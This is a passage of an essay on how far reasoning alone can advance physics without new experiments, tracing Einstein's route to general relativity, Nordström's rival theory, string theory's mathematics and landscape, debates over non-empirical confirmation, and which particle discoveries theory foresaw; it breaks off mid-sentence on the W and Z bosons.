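In *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, Norton (2018) contrasts the discovery of general relativity with Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Special relativity came out of nineteenth-century experiments on electricity and magnetism, and the light quantum came out of recent measurements of heat radiation. For general relativity, the most important observation was that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, which Galileo and Newton had known centuries earlier.

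### What he had to work with

| What Einstein had | Where it came from | What he used it for |
|---|---|---|
| All bodies fall equally fast | Pendulums, astronomy and Eötvös's balance | His starting point |
| Special relativity | Experiments on electricity, magnetism and light | Ruling out a force that acts instantly |
| Newton's law for weak gravity | Two centuries of astronomy | A limit that any new theory had to match |
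| Conservation of energy and momentum | Experiments throughout physics | Rejecting candidate equations |
| Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds a century | Records of Mercury's position | A final check |

In Newton's theory, it is a coincidence that all bodies fall at the same rate. A body's inertial mass measures how strongly it resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's pendulum experiments showed that the two are equal to within about one part in a thousand. The physicist Loránd Eötvös later hung different materials from the ends of a suspended rod. Gravity pulls on their gravitational mass, while the effect of the Earth's rotation depends on their inertial mass, so any mismatch would have turned the rod. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) puts Eötvös's precision at one part in a billion. Einstein recalled that he had never seriously doubted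 the equality, and that he probably learned of Eötvös's experiments only later.

Special relativity rested partly on an experiment from 1887. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for a change in the speed of light caused by the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to hide the effect, while Einstein dropped the ether altogether. Djajadikerta points out in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that both theories at first explained the data about equally well, so Einstein's preference was based on simplicity.

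Mercury's anomaly is in the slow movement of its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, around the Sun. In Newton's theory, the other planets account for about 530 arcseconds of this motion per century. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Astronomers measured about 43 arcseconds more, an excess that would take about three million years to add up to one full turn.

These facts contain few precise numbers. Knowing a ratio to one part in a billion provides about 30 bits of information. Einstein quoted Mercury's excess precession as 45 arcseconds per century with an error of 5, which provides about three bits. But he also knew the laws of mechanics and electromagnetism, which summarised an enormous number of earlier measurements.

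### The falling box

In 1907 Einstein was writing a review of special relativity and tried to make Newton's gravity obey it. In the simplest version, a body moving sideways at speed v falls with an acceleration of

g(1 − v²/c²)

A hot gas would then fall more slowly than a cold one, because its molecules move faster. Einstein thought this contradicted the principle that all bodies fall at the same rate, and he gave up on theories of this kind.

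No experiment had forced Einstein to reject scalar theories of gravity that were compatible with special relativity. Air molecules at room temperature move at about 500 metres a second, which in such a theory would change how fast the air falls by a few parts in a trillion, hundreds of times too little for Eötvös to detect. Einstein was trusting that all bodies fall equally to a much higher precision than anyone had tested. Norton (2005), in *Einstein, Nordström and the Early Demise of Scalar, Lorentz Covariant Theories*, calls his judgement overly hasty, because other physicists soon learned how to build such theories with equal inertial and gravitational masses.

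Einstein turned instead to the resemblance between gravity and acceleration. His equivalence principle is the assumption that no experiment can distinguish a closed box accelerating steadily upwards in empty space from one at rest in uniform gravity. The principle gave him one case of gravity that he could calculate with special relativity alone. A light beam crossing the accelerating box reaches the far wall slightly lower than it started, so gravity must bend light. In 1911 he realised that astronomers could check this by looking for a shift in the positions of stars near the Sun.

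By early 1912 Einstein had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, but its equation failed a mathematical test because it implied that a rigid, weightless frame with several masses fixed to it would start to move by itself. He could fix this only by letting the energy of the gravitational field produce gravity too, which is also the key step in Deser's later derivation of general relativity from a graviton. With this change, the equivalence principle held only in infinitely small regions. Norton finds that Einstein did the same in 1913, weakening his grand principles when they conflicted with the conservation of energy and momentum.

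### The right equations, rejected

In August 1912 Einstein moved to Zurich and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. Grossmann introduced him to the mathematics of curved spaces that Riemann had begun and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had developed. Describing gravity this way took ten numbers at each point of spacetime, where Newton had needed one. Einstein also wanted general covariance, which means that the equations keep the same form in any coordinates. Very few expressions in Riemann's geometry meet that requirement.

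Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, describes how Einstein then worked from two directions. He either started with physical requirements, such as Newton's law for weak gravity and the conservation of energy, and tested whether the result was covariant, or started with a covariant expression and tested whether it met the physical requirements. Both routes gave the same law of energy conservation, and he wrote "Stimmt" ("correct") at the bottom of the page, but they kept giving different equations for gravity.

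Einstein's notebook shows that he had nearly found the answer. *Arch and scaffold* (Janssen and Renn, 2015) reproduces a page on which he wrote "probable gravitation tensor" under an expression he would publish three years later. He rejected it because he mistakenly thought it conflicted with Newton's law and with energy conservation. Norton attributes much of this error to an assumption that space stays flat wherever gravity is weak. Janssen and Renn add that Einstein treated a choice of coordinates as a permanent part of the theory, when it should only have simplified one calculation.

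In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published what are now called the Entwurf ("outline") equations, which satisfied the physical requirements but were not generally covariant. Einstein defended them for two years, even though they explained only about 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century in the motion of Mercury's perihelion that Newtonian gravity left unexplained. In September 1915 he discovered that they did not treat rotation as he had believed, and in October he found that his proof of their uniqueness was faulty.

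Most of the delay after 1912 therefore occurred because Einstein had misjudged what a set of equations implied, a mistake he could have found without any new measurement. This part of the story strongly supports Yudkowsky's view that better reasoners would get more out of the same evidence.

### Four weeks in November

Einstein presented his corrections to the Prussian Academy on four consecutive Thursdays:

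| Date in 1915 | What he presented |
|---|---|
| 4 November | The equations from the notebook, valid in many coordinate systems |
| 11 November | A version valid in all coordinates, provided that all matter consists of electromagnetic fields |
| 18 November | The explanation of Mercury's orbit |
| 25 November | The final equations, with an extra term and no assumption about what matter is |

For Mercury, his theory gives an extra turning per orbit of

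6πGM ÷ (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the Sun's mass, a is the planet's average distance (half the long axis of its orbit) and e measures how stretched the orbit is. This comes to about 0.10 arcseconds, and Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43. Astronomers and physicists had measured every quantity in the formula long before, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. He told a friend that he was beside himself with joy for several days.

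But Mercury's orbit did not lead him to the final equations. He calculated the orbit using the equations for the empty space around the Sun, where the versions of 11 and 25 November agree, so matching the 43 arcseconds could not show that the earlier version was wrong. Energy conservation gave him a strong argument for the term it lacked.

David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, was working on the same problem. He had heard Einstein lecture on the Entwurf theory that summer, and on 20 November he submitted a paper whose published version contains the final equations. The printer's proofs show that his original draft did not state them. Norton considers Hilbert extremely close, because the draft contained a recipe from which the equations follow by routine calculation. Janssen and Renn think the draft was still closer in important ways to the Entwurf theory than to the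 final one. Even so, starting from Einstein's physical ideas, Hilbert got most of the way to the final theory in less than five months.

### How Einstein retold the story

In March 1914, while he still believed the Entwurf equations, Einstein told his friend Michele Besso that the mathematics of covariance had been "only an impediment". In December 1915 he told Besso that the most obvious equations had been right and that he had rejected them because of mistaken physical objections. By his 1933 Oxford lecture, he was presenting general relativity as a success of mathematical simplicity.

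Norton thinks Einstein drew this lesson honestly from experience. Trusting physical arguments had delayed him by nearly three years, and he then reached the answer within weeks by relying on the mathematics. Janssen and Renn call his later accounts "highly misleading" and think they mainly served to justify how he was working by the time he gave them. In their reconstruction, he changed one definition in the Entwurf theory, replacing a single term for the gravitational field with a sum of three. This change led him back to the notebook's equations and preserved what he had already proved about energy conservation. Einstein called the old definition a "fateful prejudice".

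Janssen and Renn concede that no surviving document shows whether Einstein first changed the definition or first went back to Riemann's geometry. Either way, he needed both. The geometry ensured the equations were covariant enough, and the physical derivation ensured they conserved energy.

### Nordström's theory

If consistency had been enough, Einstein would have had a serious problem with Gunnar Nordström. Between 1912 and 1914 this Finnish physicist developed a theory of gravity with one number at each point instead of ten. It obeyed special relativity, conserved energy and, after much advice from Einstein, made inertial and gravitational mass equal. In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that it too describes a curved spacetime, with a very short equation:

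R = kT

R is a single number for the curvature at a point, T is a number that depends on the energy and pressure of the matter there, and k is a constant. They got this theory from the mathematics of the Entwurf by adding only one assumption, that some coordinates exist in which the speed of light is the same everywhere.

In a lecture in September 1913, Einstein treated Nordström's theory as the only serious competitor to his own, and no observation at the time favoured either. Norton reports that Einstein's only objection was that a body's inertia in Nordström's theory did not come entirely from the other matter in the universe, as he thought it should. It does not in general relativity either, and Einstein eventually abandoned the idea, so his reason for backing the better approach turned out to be wrong.

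Observation did what this argument could not:

| | Mercury's extra turning (arcseconds a century) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nordström | −7 | 0 |
| Entwurf | 18 | 0.84 |
| General relativity | 43 | 1.7 |
| Measured | about 43 | 1.6 and 2.0 (two expeditions, 1919) |

Nordström's theory predicts that Mercury's perihelion precesses backwards. It also predicts that gravity doesn't bend light, because gravity in the theory acts only on matter whose stress-energy tensor has a nonzero trace, and the trace for light is zero. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich went to Crimea to photograph the eclipse of August 1914 and measure how much the sun bends starlight, but Russia interned him when war broke out. Good photographs could have shown Einstein that the Entwurf and Nordström's theory were both wrong more than a year before he finished general relativity.

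Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for half a century, but hardly anyone used this evidence to judge theories of gravity. In 1914 Nordström calculated that, under his theory, the Earth's orbit would rotate backwards by a tiny amount, and he declared the theory in excellent agreement with experience. Norton considers this reasonable by the standards of the day, which changed only when Einstein explained Mercury's orbit.

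The 30 bits in Eötvös's result don't help distinguish the two theories, because both predict that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Their predictions for Mercury's orbit differ by 50 arcseconds, and the measurement error was about 5. That would provide around 70 bits of evidence on average, compared with less than 10⁻¹⁵ from the falling apple. But something other than the laws of gravity might have been disturbing Mercury, and even a 1% chance of that reduces the evidence to six or seven bits.

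### Neptune, Vulcan and a new exponent

When Le Verrier reported Mercury's anomaly in 1859, astronomers had good reason to suspect that an unseen body was disturbing its orbit, because Neptune had already explained the irregular motion of Uranus. Johann Galle had found Neptune in September 1846, on his first night of looking, within a degree of the place Le Verrier predicted. Soon after the 1859 report, a country doctor wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a small planet crossing the Sun, and Le Verrier believed him. Astronomers searched for this planet, named Vulcan, during eclipses for decades. By 1908 their photographs had convinced most of them that nothing near the Sun was big enough to cause the anomaly.

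Other astronomers proposed changing the law of gravity instead. In 1894 Asaph Hall noted that Mercury's orbit could be explained if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. In 1898 a German schoolteacher, Paul Gerber, published the same formula for Mercury that Einstein later found, based on an argument about the speed of gravity that physicists could not make sense of. A hidden planet, a new exponent, Gerber's formula and general relativity could therefore all account for Mercury's 43 arcseconds. Studies of the Moon's motion soon ruled out Hall's exponent.

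Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suspects that an AI built to compress data would choose this sort of patch. An extra planet or a few more decimal places need a shorter description than curved geometry, at least until there are more observations to explain. He goes too far, though, in arguing that Newton's theory fitted so well that such an AI would have had almost no error to learn from. The anomaly was small compared with Mercury's whole motion, but it was more than eight times the measurement error, and a reasoner using Bayes' rule would have noticed it.

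### Three decades on a unified theory

After general relativity, Einstein wanted a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism. Hermann Weyl proposed one in 1918 by extending Riemann's geometry. Einstein called it a stroke of genius but thought a simple observation ruled it out. In Weyl's theory, a clock's rate depends on where the clock has been. Atoms act as clocks, because each kind emits light at definite frequencies. If their past affected those frequencies, a gas of atoms with different histories could not produce the sharp colours that physicists see.

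Einstein was less strict with his own attempts, which occupied him from the 1920s until his death in 1955. He tried new kinds of geometry and an extra dimension of space, and chose equations mainly for their mathematical simplicity. He wrote that "no collection of empirical facts however comprehensive" could lead to equations as complicated as the ones he wanted. The New Atlantis' *Einstein's Masterpiece* says he also hoped to resolve conceptual problems in quantum mechanics. None of these theories made a successful new prediction. Meanwhile, experimenters discovered the neutron and the muon, and physicists learned that nuclei involve two further forces, which his theories left out.

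Norton observes that a single success cannot distinguish a good method from a flawed one that was lucky once. He also doubts that the laws of nature tend to be mathematically simple, since mathematicians often simplify a theory's equations after physicists have found it. Einstein also had different evidence in the two searches. The fact that all bodies fall with the same acceleration had led him to connect gravity closely with motion and geometry. He had no such clue for electricity, because particles with different ratios of charge to mass accelerate differently in the same electric field.

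People who expect a superintelligence to need little data can point out that every observation needed to prefer general relativity to Nordström's theory existed before Einstein began. He spent eight years thinking, much of that time defending a mistake. Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, but doubts that it could invent them. Shalyt and colleagues note that the deepest theories often begin where data are sparse or misinterpreted.

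Those who think experiment is irreplaceable can point to Nordström's theory of gravity. A perfect mathematician in 1913 could have written down both it and general relativity and proved both consistent, but would still have needed observations of Mercury's orbit or a solar eclipse to choose between them. The spin-2 argument doesn't remove this need, since Nordström's gravity has spin 0 and it takes observation to rule that out. Astronomers had published the necessary measurements of Mercury's orbit decades earlier. Einstein found no comparable measurement to guide his unified theory.

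## String theory: fifty years of mathematics without a decisive test

Einstein worked on his unified theory with few collaborators and produced little that others could use. String theorists have pursued a similar goal since the 1970s in much larger numbers, and their mathematics has been far more successful. They have had hardly any new data to guide them, so their record is the best available evidence of how far mathematics gets in physics without experiments.

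String theory grew out of Veneziano's formula for the strong force, but it described that force poorly. As *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (Rickles, 2010) recounts, the strings needed too many dimensions and produced a massless spin-2 particle that didn't belong in a theory of nuclear collisions. In the early 1970s physicists found that quarks and gluons explained the strong force better. But Tamiaki Yoneya, and independently Joël Scherk and John Schwarz, realised that the unwanted particle could be the graviton. By the spin-2 argument, string theory therefore includes Einstein's gravity automatically.

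### Strings, hidden dimensions and the Planck energy

A string in this theory has length but no thickness. It can vibrate in many patterns, and from a distance each pattern looks like a particle with its own mass and spin. Replacing point particles with strings also helps with a problem that has blocked other attempts at quantum gravity. When theorists calculate quantum corrections to the gravity of point particles, they keep getting new infinities, and they need a new measured number to cancel each one. Strings never meet at a single point, and as far as theorists have checked, these infinities don't appear.

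A theory of superstrings (strings with supersymmetry) can satisfy both quantum mechanics and special relativity only if spacetime has ten dimensions. People observe four, so theorists assume that the other six are curled up too small to see. The shape of those six determines which particles and forces exist in the four large dimensions. In 1985 Philip Candelas, Gary Horowitz, Andrew Strominger and Edward Witten proposed shapes called Calabi–Yau spaces. In the simplest models, the number of particle families is half the absolute value of the space's Euler number, a whole number that describes its shape. Nature has three families, so theorists looked for a space with an Euler number of 6 or −6. Gang Tian and Shing-Tung Yau found one, though Rickles notes that it has competitors.

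To see a string directly, experimenters would probably need collisions near the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity between particles becomes as strong as the other forces. (One GeV is roughly the energy in a proton's mass.) The Large Hadron Collider reaches about 10⁴ GeV, which is too low by a factor of about 10¹⁵. With the same magnets, a collider's energy grows in proportion to its size, so the LHC's 27-kilometre ring would have to be more than 2,000 light years around.

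The strings or the extra dimensions might be larger than this, in which case a smaller machine could detect them. Denef and Douglas point out in *Computational complexity of the landscape I* that such a discovery would be revolutionary, but that failing to make it would generally not count against the theory, because it also has consistent solutions with tiny extra dimensions. Observing something that string theory can't reproduce, such as a violation of a basic symmetry between matter and antimatter, could refute it, but nobody has observed anything of the kind so far.

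### Counting curves

In 1991 Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes used string theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics. They studied a quintic, a space defined by an equation of the fifth degree. This one is a six-dimensional Calabi–Yau space, and mathematicians wanted to know how many curves of each degree it contains. Straight lines have degree one, curves such as circles have degree two, and curves that twist through space can have degree three or more. In the nineteenth century Hermann Schubert had counted 2,875 lines, and in 1986 Sheldon Katz had counted 609,250 curves of degree two.

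The physicists relied on a guess that every Calabi–Yau space has a partner whose Euler number has the opposite sign. In SMRI's *Oxford University mathematicians Xenia de la Ossa and Philip Candelas in conversation* (2024), an interview by a mathematical institute in Sydney, Candelas recalls that the guess arose because reversing the sign changes nothing in the physics. He calls this "a weak argument", but when his students Monika Lynker and Rolf Schimmrigk helped him list about 6,000 examples, nearly all of them came in such pairs. The quintic, for example, has one parameter for its size and 101 for its shape, which gives an Euler number of 2 × (1 − 101) = −200. Its mirror partner has 101 parameters for its size and one for its shape, which gives +200.

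Mirror symmetry is the claim that strings behave identically on both spaces. The calculation used it as follows:

1. Choose a quantity that describes how strongly three particles interact. On the quintic it is hard to calculate, because strings can wrap around curves in the space and every curve adds a quantum correction.
2. Calculate the same quantity on the mirror space, where it has no quantum corrections.
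3. Translate the answer back to the quintic and write it as 5 + n₁q/(1 − q) + 2³n₂q²/(1 − q²) + 3³n₃q³/(1 − q³) + …, where q is a variable related to the quintic's size and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of curves of degrees one, two and three.

The mirror space gives a coefficient of 8,564,575,000 for q³. The 2,875 lines contribute 2,875 of this, and dividing the rest by 27 gives 317,206,375 curves of degree three. The same formula gives the count for every higher degree.

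Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had computed the degree-three number by conventional methods and got a very different answer from the physicists'. Many mathematicians understood their method and so trusted them. Ellingsrud and Strømme then found an error in their computer code, and their corrected answer agreed with the physicists'. Candelas remembers that the mathematician Herb Clemens announced the news in an email reading "Physics wins". In 1996, Alexander Givental proved the physicists' statement about the counts, according to *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024).

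Mirror symmetry is still producing new mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *String Theory Inspires a Brilliant, Baffling New Math Proof* describes a proof that Maxim Kontsevich and three colleagues posted in August 2025. They used curve counts to show that most degree-three equations in five variables have no simple recipe that generates all their solutions. Progress on the question had been stalled for decades, and specialists were still studying the unfamiliar methods at the end of 2025.

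These successes show that physical reasoning can find mathematical truths before mathematicians can prove them. But the number of degree-three curves on a quintic, 317,206,375, doesn't depend on whether electrons are strings. The calculation tested whether string theory's mathematics is consistent, and the mathematics could have failed that test.

### Black holes and a theory without gravity

The best-known calculation about gravity concerns the entropy of black holes. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking concluded that a black hole's entropy is

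S = A/4

where A is the area of its surface, measured in squares one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) wide. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, S is about 10⁷⁷. Nobody knew what the arrangements were.

In 1996 Strominger and Vafa, in *Microscopic Origin of the Bekenstein-Hawking Entropy*, counted them for one special kind of black hole. They started with forces so weak that the object isn't a black hole at all. It is a collection of branes, surfaces on which strings can end, wrapped around the hidden dimensions. In that form theorists can count its states. Supersymmetry protects the count as the forces grow stronger and the object turns into a black hole. With two kinds of charge, Q_H and Q_F, the two routes give:

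| Method | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Counting the states of the branes | 2π√(Q_H(½Q_F² + 1)) |
| One quarter of the black hole's area | 2π√(½Q_H Q_F²) |

The extra 1 hardly matters when the charges are large, which is the only case where the area formula is reliable. Strominger and Vafa obtained the factor of one quarter without adjusting anything. The standard calculation in loop quantum gravity, a rival theory, also gives an entropy proportional to area, but theorists have to choose the value of a free parameter to get the quarter.

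The black hole in the calculation has five large dimensions, exact supersymmetry and as much charge as its mass allows, whereas real black holes have four dimensions and almost no charge. *Conceptual Analysis of Black Hole Entropy in String Theory* (2019) lists later calculations for spinning and four-dimensional black holes and for some with less than the maximum charge. All of them reproduce a formula that nobody has checked by observation. A black hole with the Sun's mass should have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, so its radiation is far too faint to detect against the much warmer background of space.

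The next year Maldacena, in *The Large N Limit of Superconformal field theories and supergravity*, conjectured that some string theories are equivalent to theories with no gravity. His main example pairs strings in a curved ten-dimensional spacetime with a Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. The radius of the curved space, in string lengths, is

(4πgN)^¼

where g is the strength of the string interactions and N sets the number of fields in the Yang–Mills theory. When gN is large, the usual methods for Yang–Mills theory break down, but the space is so gently curved that Einstein's gravity is a good approximation. Theorists can then answer a hard question about particles by solving an easier one about gravity.

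The gauge–gravity correspondence has passed many mathematical checks, though nobody has proved it in general. It has also been useful in laboratory physics. Rickles mentions models of high-temperature superconductors and of the hot fluid of quarks and gluons that forms when colliders smash heavy nuclei together, but he notes that these models depend mainly on principles more general than string theory. A good prediction for the fluid is therefore weak evidence that particles are strings. Maldacena's example of the correspondence has a negative cosmological constant, while the universe appears to have a positive one.

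### The landscape

If string theory had only one solution, theorists could calculate the masses of all the particles and compare them with experiment. In the mid-1980s, many people expected a single solution. In *Big Numbers in String Theory*, Schellekens (2016) remembers a leading physicist at CERN reacting to a paper on new solutions with "this paper cannot be correct, because string theory is unique". In 1986 Schellekens and two colleagues found so many four-dimensional solutions that he gave up hope of a unique one.

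Most of the solutions come from fluxes, which are similar to magnetic fields and thread the holes in the hidden dimensions. Each flux takes only whole-number values, and 500 fluxes with ten possible values each would give 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations. People usually quote that figure for the whole "landscape" of solutions, but it is a rough estimate. *Inflation and String Theory* (2014) warns that it counts solutions of a simplified problem, which leaves out some of the fields and doesn't establish that each solution would be stable. A later estimate that Schellekens cites is 10²⁷²⁰⁰⁰.

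Even so, picking one solution out of 10⁵⁰⁰ takes only 500 × log₂10 ≈ 1,661 bits, or about 208 bytes. For the larger estimate, it takes about 113 kilobytes. The LHC produces more data than that in a fraction of a second, so a shortage of raw data can't be what keeps physicists from identifying the right solution.

Physicists have too few measurements that can distinguish one string theory solution from another. Even knowing the Standard Model's 26 numbers to ten digits each would supply only about 860 of the 1,661 bits needed to pick out one solution. The cosmological constant would supply about 400 more, because it is so close to zero on the scale theorists expect. If the solutions were spread evenly over all these values, about 10¹¹⁸ of them would still fit. To choose among those, physicists would need more precise measurements or new phenomena.

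The large number of solutions could explain why the cosmological constant is so small. If there are many more than 10¹²⁰ solutions with different values of the constant, some should by chance have a value as small as the observed one. People could exist only in a universe with such a small value, because a much larger one would have made the universe fly apart or collapse before stars formed. Schellekens came to think that the evidence supported just such a theory with many solutions. Critics reply that this kind of explanation could accommodate almost any result compatible with life.

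### Could a better mathematician find our solution?

Denef and Douglas give a reason to doubt that an AI would be well placed to search the landscape. In a simplified model, each flux contributes to the cosmological constant, and the contributions have to cancel almost perfectly. With 400 contributions that can each be positive or negative, there are about 10¹²⁰ combinations. Checking a proposed combination only requires adding up 400 numbers, but finding one that works is an NP-complete problem. Every known method for solving such problems takes exponentially longer as the problem grows, at least in the worst cases.

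*Understanding the landscape*, a summary by Douglas, estimates that someone might have to examine 10¹²² candidate solutions. A computer that tested a billion billion every second would need about 10⁸⁶ times the age of the universe. Denef and Douglas conclude that people might one day have convincing evidence that string theory is right and still never find the solution that describes our universe. They add that this wouldn't make the theory untestable, since physicists test theories of disordered magnets that pose equally hard problems.

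*Fast optimization algorithms and the cosmological constant* (2017) draws a sharper contrast between calculation and measurement. In a model of this type, each field is in one of two states, so a solution is a string of bits. Calculating a suitable string from the theory is extremely hard, but an experimenter who could measure the fields would read it off directly. A few hundred measurements would replace a calculation that no computer could finish, which is the reverse of the usual hope that a superintelligence could replace measurement with calculation.

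The result is about worst cases, and the real landscape may have patterns that a clever enough mathematician could exploit. Denef and Douglas also assume, for the sake of argument, that theorists can calculate exactly which particles and forces each solution produces. Theorists currently can't, and string theory doesn't even have a complete definition. Mathematical power would help a great deal here. An AI that could calculate the predictions of any given solution might discover that whole regions of the landscape conflict with what physicists already know, or that all the solutions share some feature that experimenters could look for.

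### The dispute over support without experiments

Many string theorists are confident in their theory despite all this. The philosopher Richard Dawid defended them in his 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method*. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) and *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) both set out his three arguments:

- **No alternatives.** Physicists have looked hard for another theory that unites all the forces, including gravity, and haven't found one.
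- **Unexpected explanation.** The theory turned out to explain things it wasn't designed for, such as the entropy of black holes.
- **Past success.** Earlier theories that physicists trusted for similar reasons, such as the Standard Model, later passed experimental tests.

Dawid thinks the three arguments work best in combination. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) explains that at least two of them should hold, and preferably all three, because each is meant to show that few rival theories are left to find.

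The strength of the first argument depends on how likely the search was to find any rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist sees a 10% chance that string theory has no viable rivals. If rivals do exist, physicists had a 50% chance of missing them. By Bayes' rule, their failure to find any raises the 10% to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. If the search had only a 1% chance of missing them, the result would be about 92%. A superhuman mathematician who searched thoroughly and found nothing would therefore make Dawid's argument much stronger without any new experiments.

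Carlo Rovelli, one of the founders of loop quantum gravity, criticizes this argument in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016). He says that alternatives to string theory do exist, and that any theory lacks alternatives under suitable assumptions, which may be wrong. Even a perfect search would miss the alternatives that its assumptions exclude. For example, requiring a single theory of all the forces excludes loop quantum gravity, which its supporters offer as a theory of gravity alone. The argument from past success is also weaker than it looks. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* notes that general relativity would be an awkward example, because Einstein was checking his equations against Mercury's orbit while he developed them.

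In a 2014 Nature article, *Defend the Integrity of Physics*, George Ellis and Joe Silk objected to the idea that a sufficiently elegant theory doesn't need experimental tests, and asked what evidence would persuade supporters of such theories that they were wrong. In *Not Even Wrong* (2006), a book named after a remark attributed to Wolfgang Pauli, Peter Woit argued that string theory predicts too little to be refuted.

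In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid answers that he means confirmation in the Bayesian sense, in which anything that raises a theory's probability confirms it to some degree. He doesn't claim that this replaces experiment. The two sides are therefore closer than they sound, since Rovelli accepts that scientists use non-empirical arguments to decide what to work on. They still disagree about how much confidence these arguments justify, and Rovelli thinks scientists are too good at finding reasons for what they already believe.

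Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) raises a different problem, that a theory can lead to good mathematics and still be wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms were knots in the ether. His idea led Peter Guthrie Tait to classify knots, and knot theory flourished as a branch of mathematics, but atoms aren't knots. Rickles replies that physicists had good reason to take Kelvin's theory seriously until better evidence arrived, and that knots later proved useful elsewhere in physics. He thinks string theory's surprising mathematical results similarly count in its favour, though less than an experiment would.

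Smolin has the stronger argument. Mathematical success is evidence for a theory only if false theories are less likely to achieve it, and Kelvin's theory clearly achieved it despite being false. Rickles is right that the curve counts could have come out wrong, which would have damaged string theory. Passing that check makes string theory more likely to be consistent, but loop quantum gravity might be consistent too. Candelas doubts that such a rich theory could be unrelated to the physical world, but admits that "we don't have a hard prediction". Hontas Farmer argues in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) that a better candidate theory written by an AI would also lack evidence.

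### The swampland and dark energy

The most active attempt to get predictions from string theory involves working out what the theory forbids. Many theories of particles and gravity seem consistent at ordinary energies but might have no consistent version at the Planck energy. Physicists call these theories the swampland and have proposed conjectures about how to recognise them. If the conjectures are right, theorists can test string theory without finding the exact solution in the landscape that describes our universe, because a single observation that contradicts them would count against all the solutions at once.

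One conjecture, from 2018, concerns dark energy. Let V be the energy density of empty space and φ a field on which it depends. The conjecture requires

|dV/dφ| ≥ cV

in Planck units, where c is a positive number of roughly one. For a cosmological constant, V is positive and the slope is zero, so the conjecture rules it out. Dark energy would have to change as the field rolls down the slope, an idea known as quintessence.

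The DESI survey's signs of changing dark energy excited some string theorists. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reviews two years of work on the connection. DESI's second data release, combined with observations of supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang, hints that the density of dark energy has dropped by roughly 10% over the last several billion years. In 2025 the DESI team put the preference for changing dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of supernovae they included, which is below the five that particle physicists usually require before announcing a discovery.

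Even a firm result would be weak evidence for string theory. Physicists proposed quintessence in the 1980s without it, and quintessence can fit the same data. In DESI's best fits, the dark energy density rose before it began to fall, which the simplest quintessence models can't reproduce. The conjecture is also unproved, and other string theorists have argued since 2003 that the theory does have solutions with a positive cosmological constant. Much of the landscape argument depends on those solutions. If dark energy turned out to be constant, physicists would probably abandon the conjecture and keep string theory.

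If mathematicians proved that no solution of string theory allows a constant positive dark energy, better telescope surveys could refute the whole theory without a collider anywhere near the Planck energy. Such a proof would require a major advance in mathematics.

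## Which particle discoveries theory foresaw

Unlike string theorists, particle physicists have had a steady supply of new experimental results since the 1930s, so their record shows how often theorists predicted discoveries before experimenters made them. The last column of this table gives a judgement about whether a perfect reasoner could have inferred each discovery from earlier data.

| | Predicted | Found | Did earlier data imply it? |
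|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen and found** | | | |
| Neutrino | 1930 | 1956 | Yes, if energy is conserved |
| Omega-minus | 1962 | 1964 | Yes, from a pattern among known particles |
| W and Z bosons | 1960s | 1983 | Yes, with rough masses by the late 1970s |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | Probably its existence, but not its mass |
| **Not foreseen** | | | |
| Muon | – | 1936 | No |
| Strange particles | – | 1947 | No |
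| CP violation | – | 1964 | No, apart from a vague hint |
| Tau | – | 1975 | Possibly, from 1973 |
| Accelerating expansion of the universe | – | 1998 | Partly |
| **Foreseen and not found** | | | |
| Proton decay in the simplest unified theory | 1974 | No | The data left it open |
| Superpartners at LHC energies | 1981 | No | The data left it open |
| The most expected dark matter particles | about 1980 | No | The data left it open |

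The positron, which Dirac's equation implied, also counts as a success. The table leaves out hundreds of proposed particles that few physicists ever expected to find, so it makes theorists look more reliable than they were.

### What the successful predictions started from

In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron. If it emitted nothing else, all electrons from the same kind of nucleus should have the same energy, but James Chadwick showed in 1914 that their energies vary. To explain this, Niels Bohr was prepared to give up exact conservation of energy. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carries off the missing energy. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it beside a nuclear reactor in 1956. A better theorist could have proposed the neutrino in 1914, though Bohr's idea would still have been a serious rival.

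Murray Gell-Mann predicted the omega-minus particle from a gap in a pattern. By 1962 physicists knew nine short-lived particles that fitted a triangle with ten places. The masses in successive rows were about 1.23, 1.38 and 1.53 GeV, so he predicted that the missing particle would have a mass of about 1.68 GeV. Experimenters at Brookhaven National Laboratory found it in 1964 with almost exactly that mass.

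The theory that predicted the W and Z bosons contains an angle, θ, that somebody has to measure. Leaving out small quantum corrections, it gives

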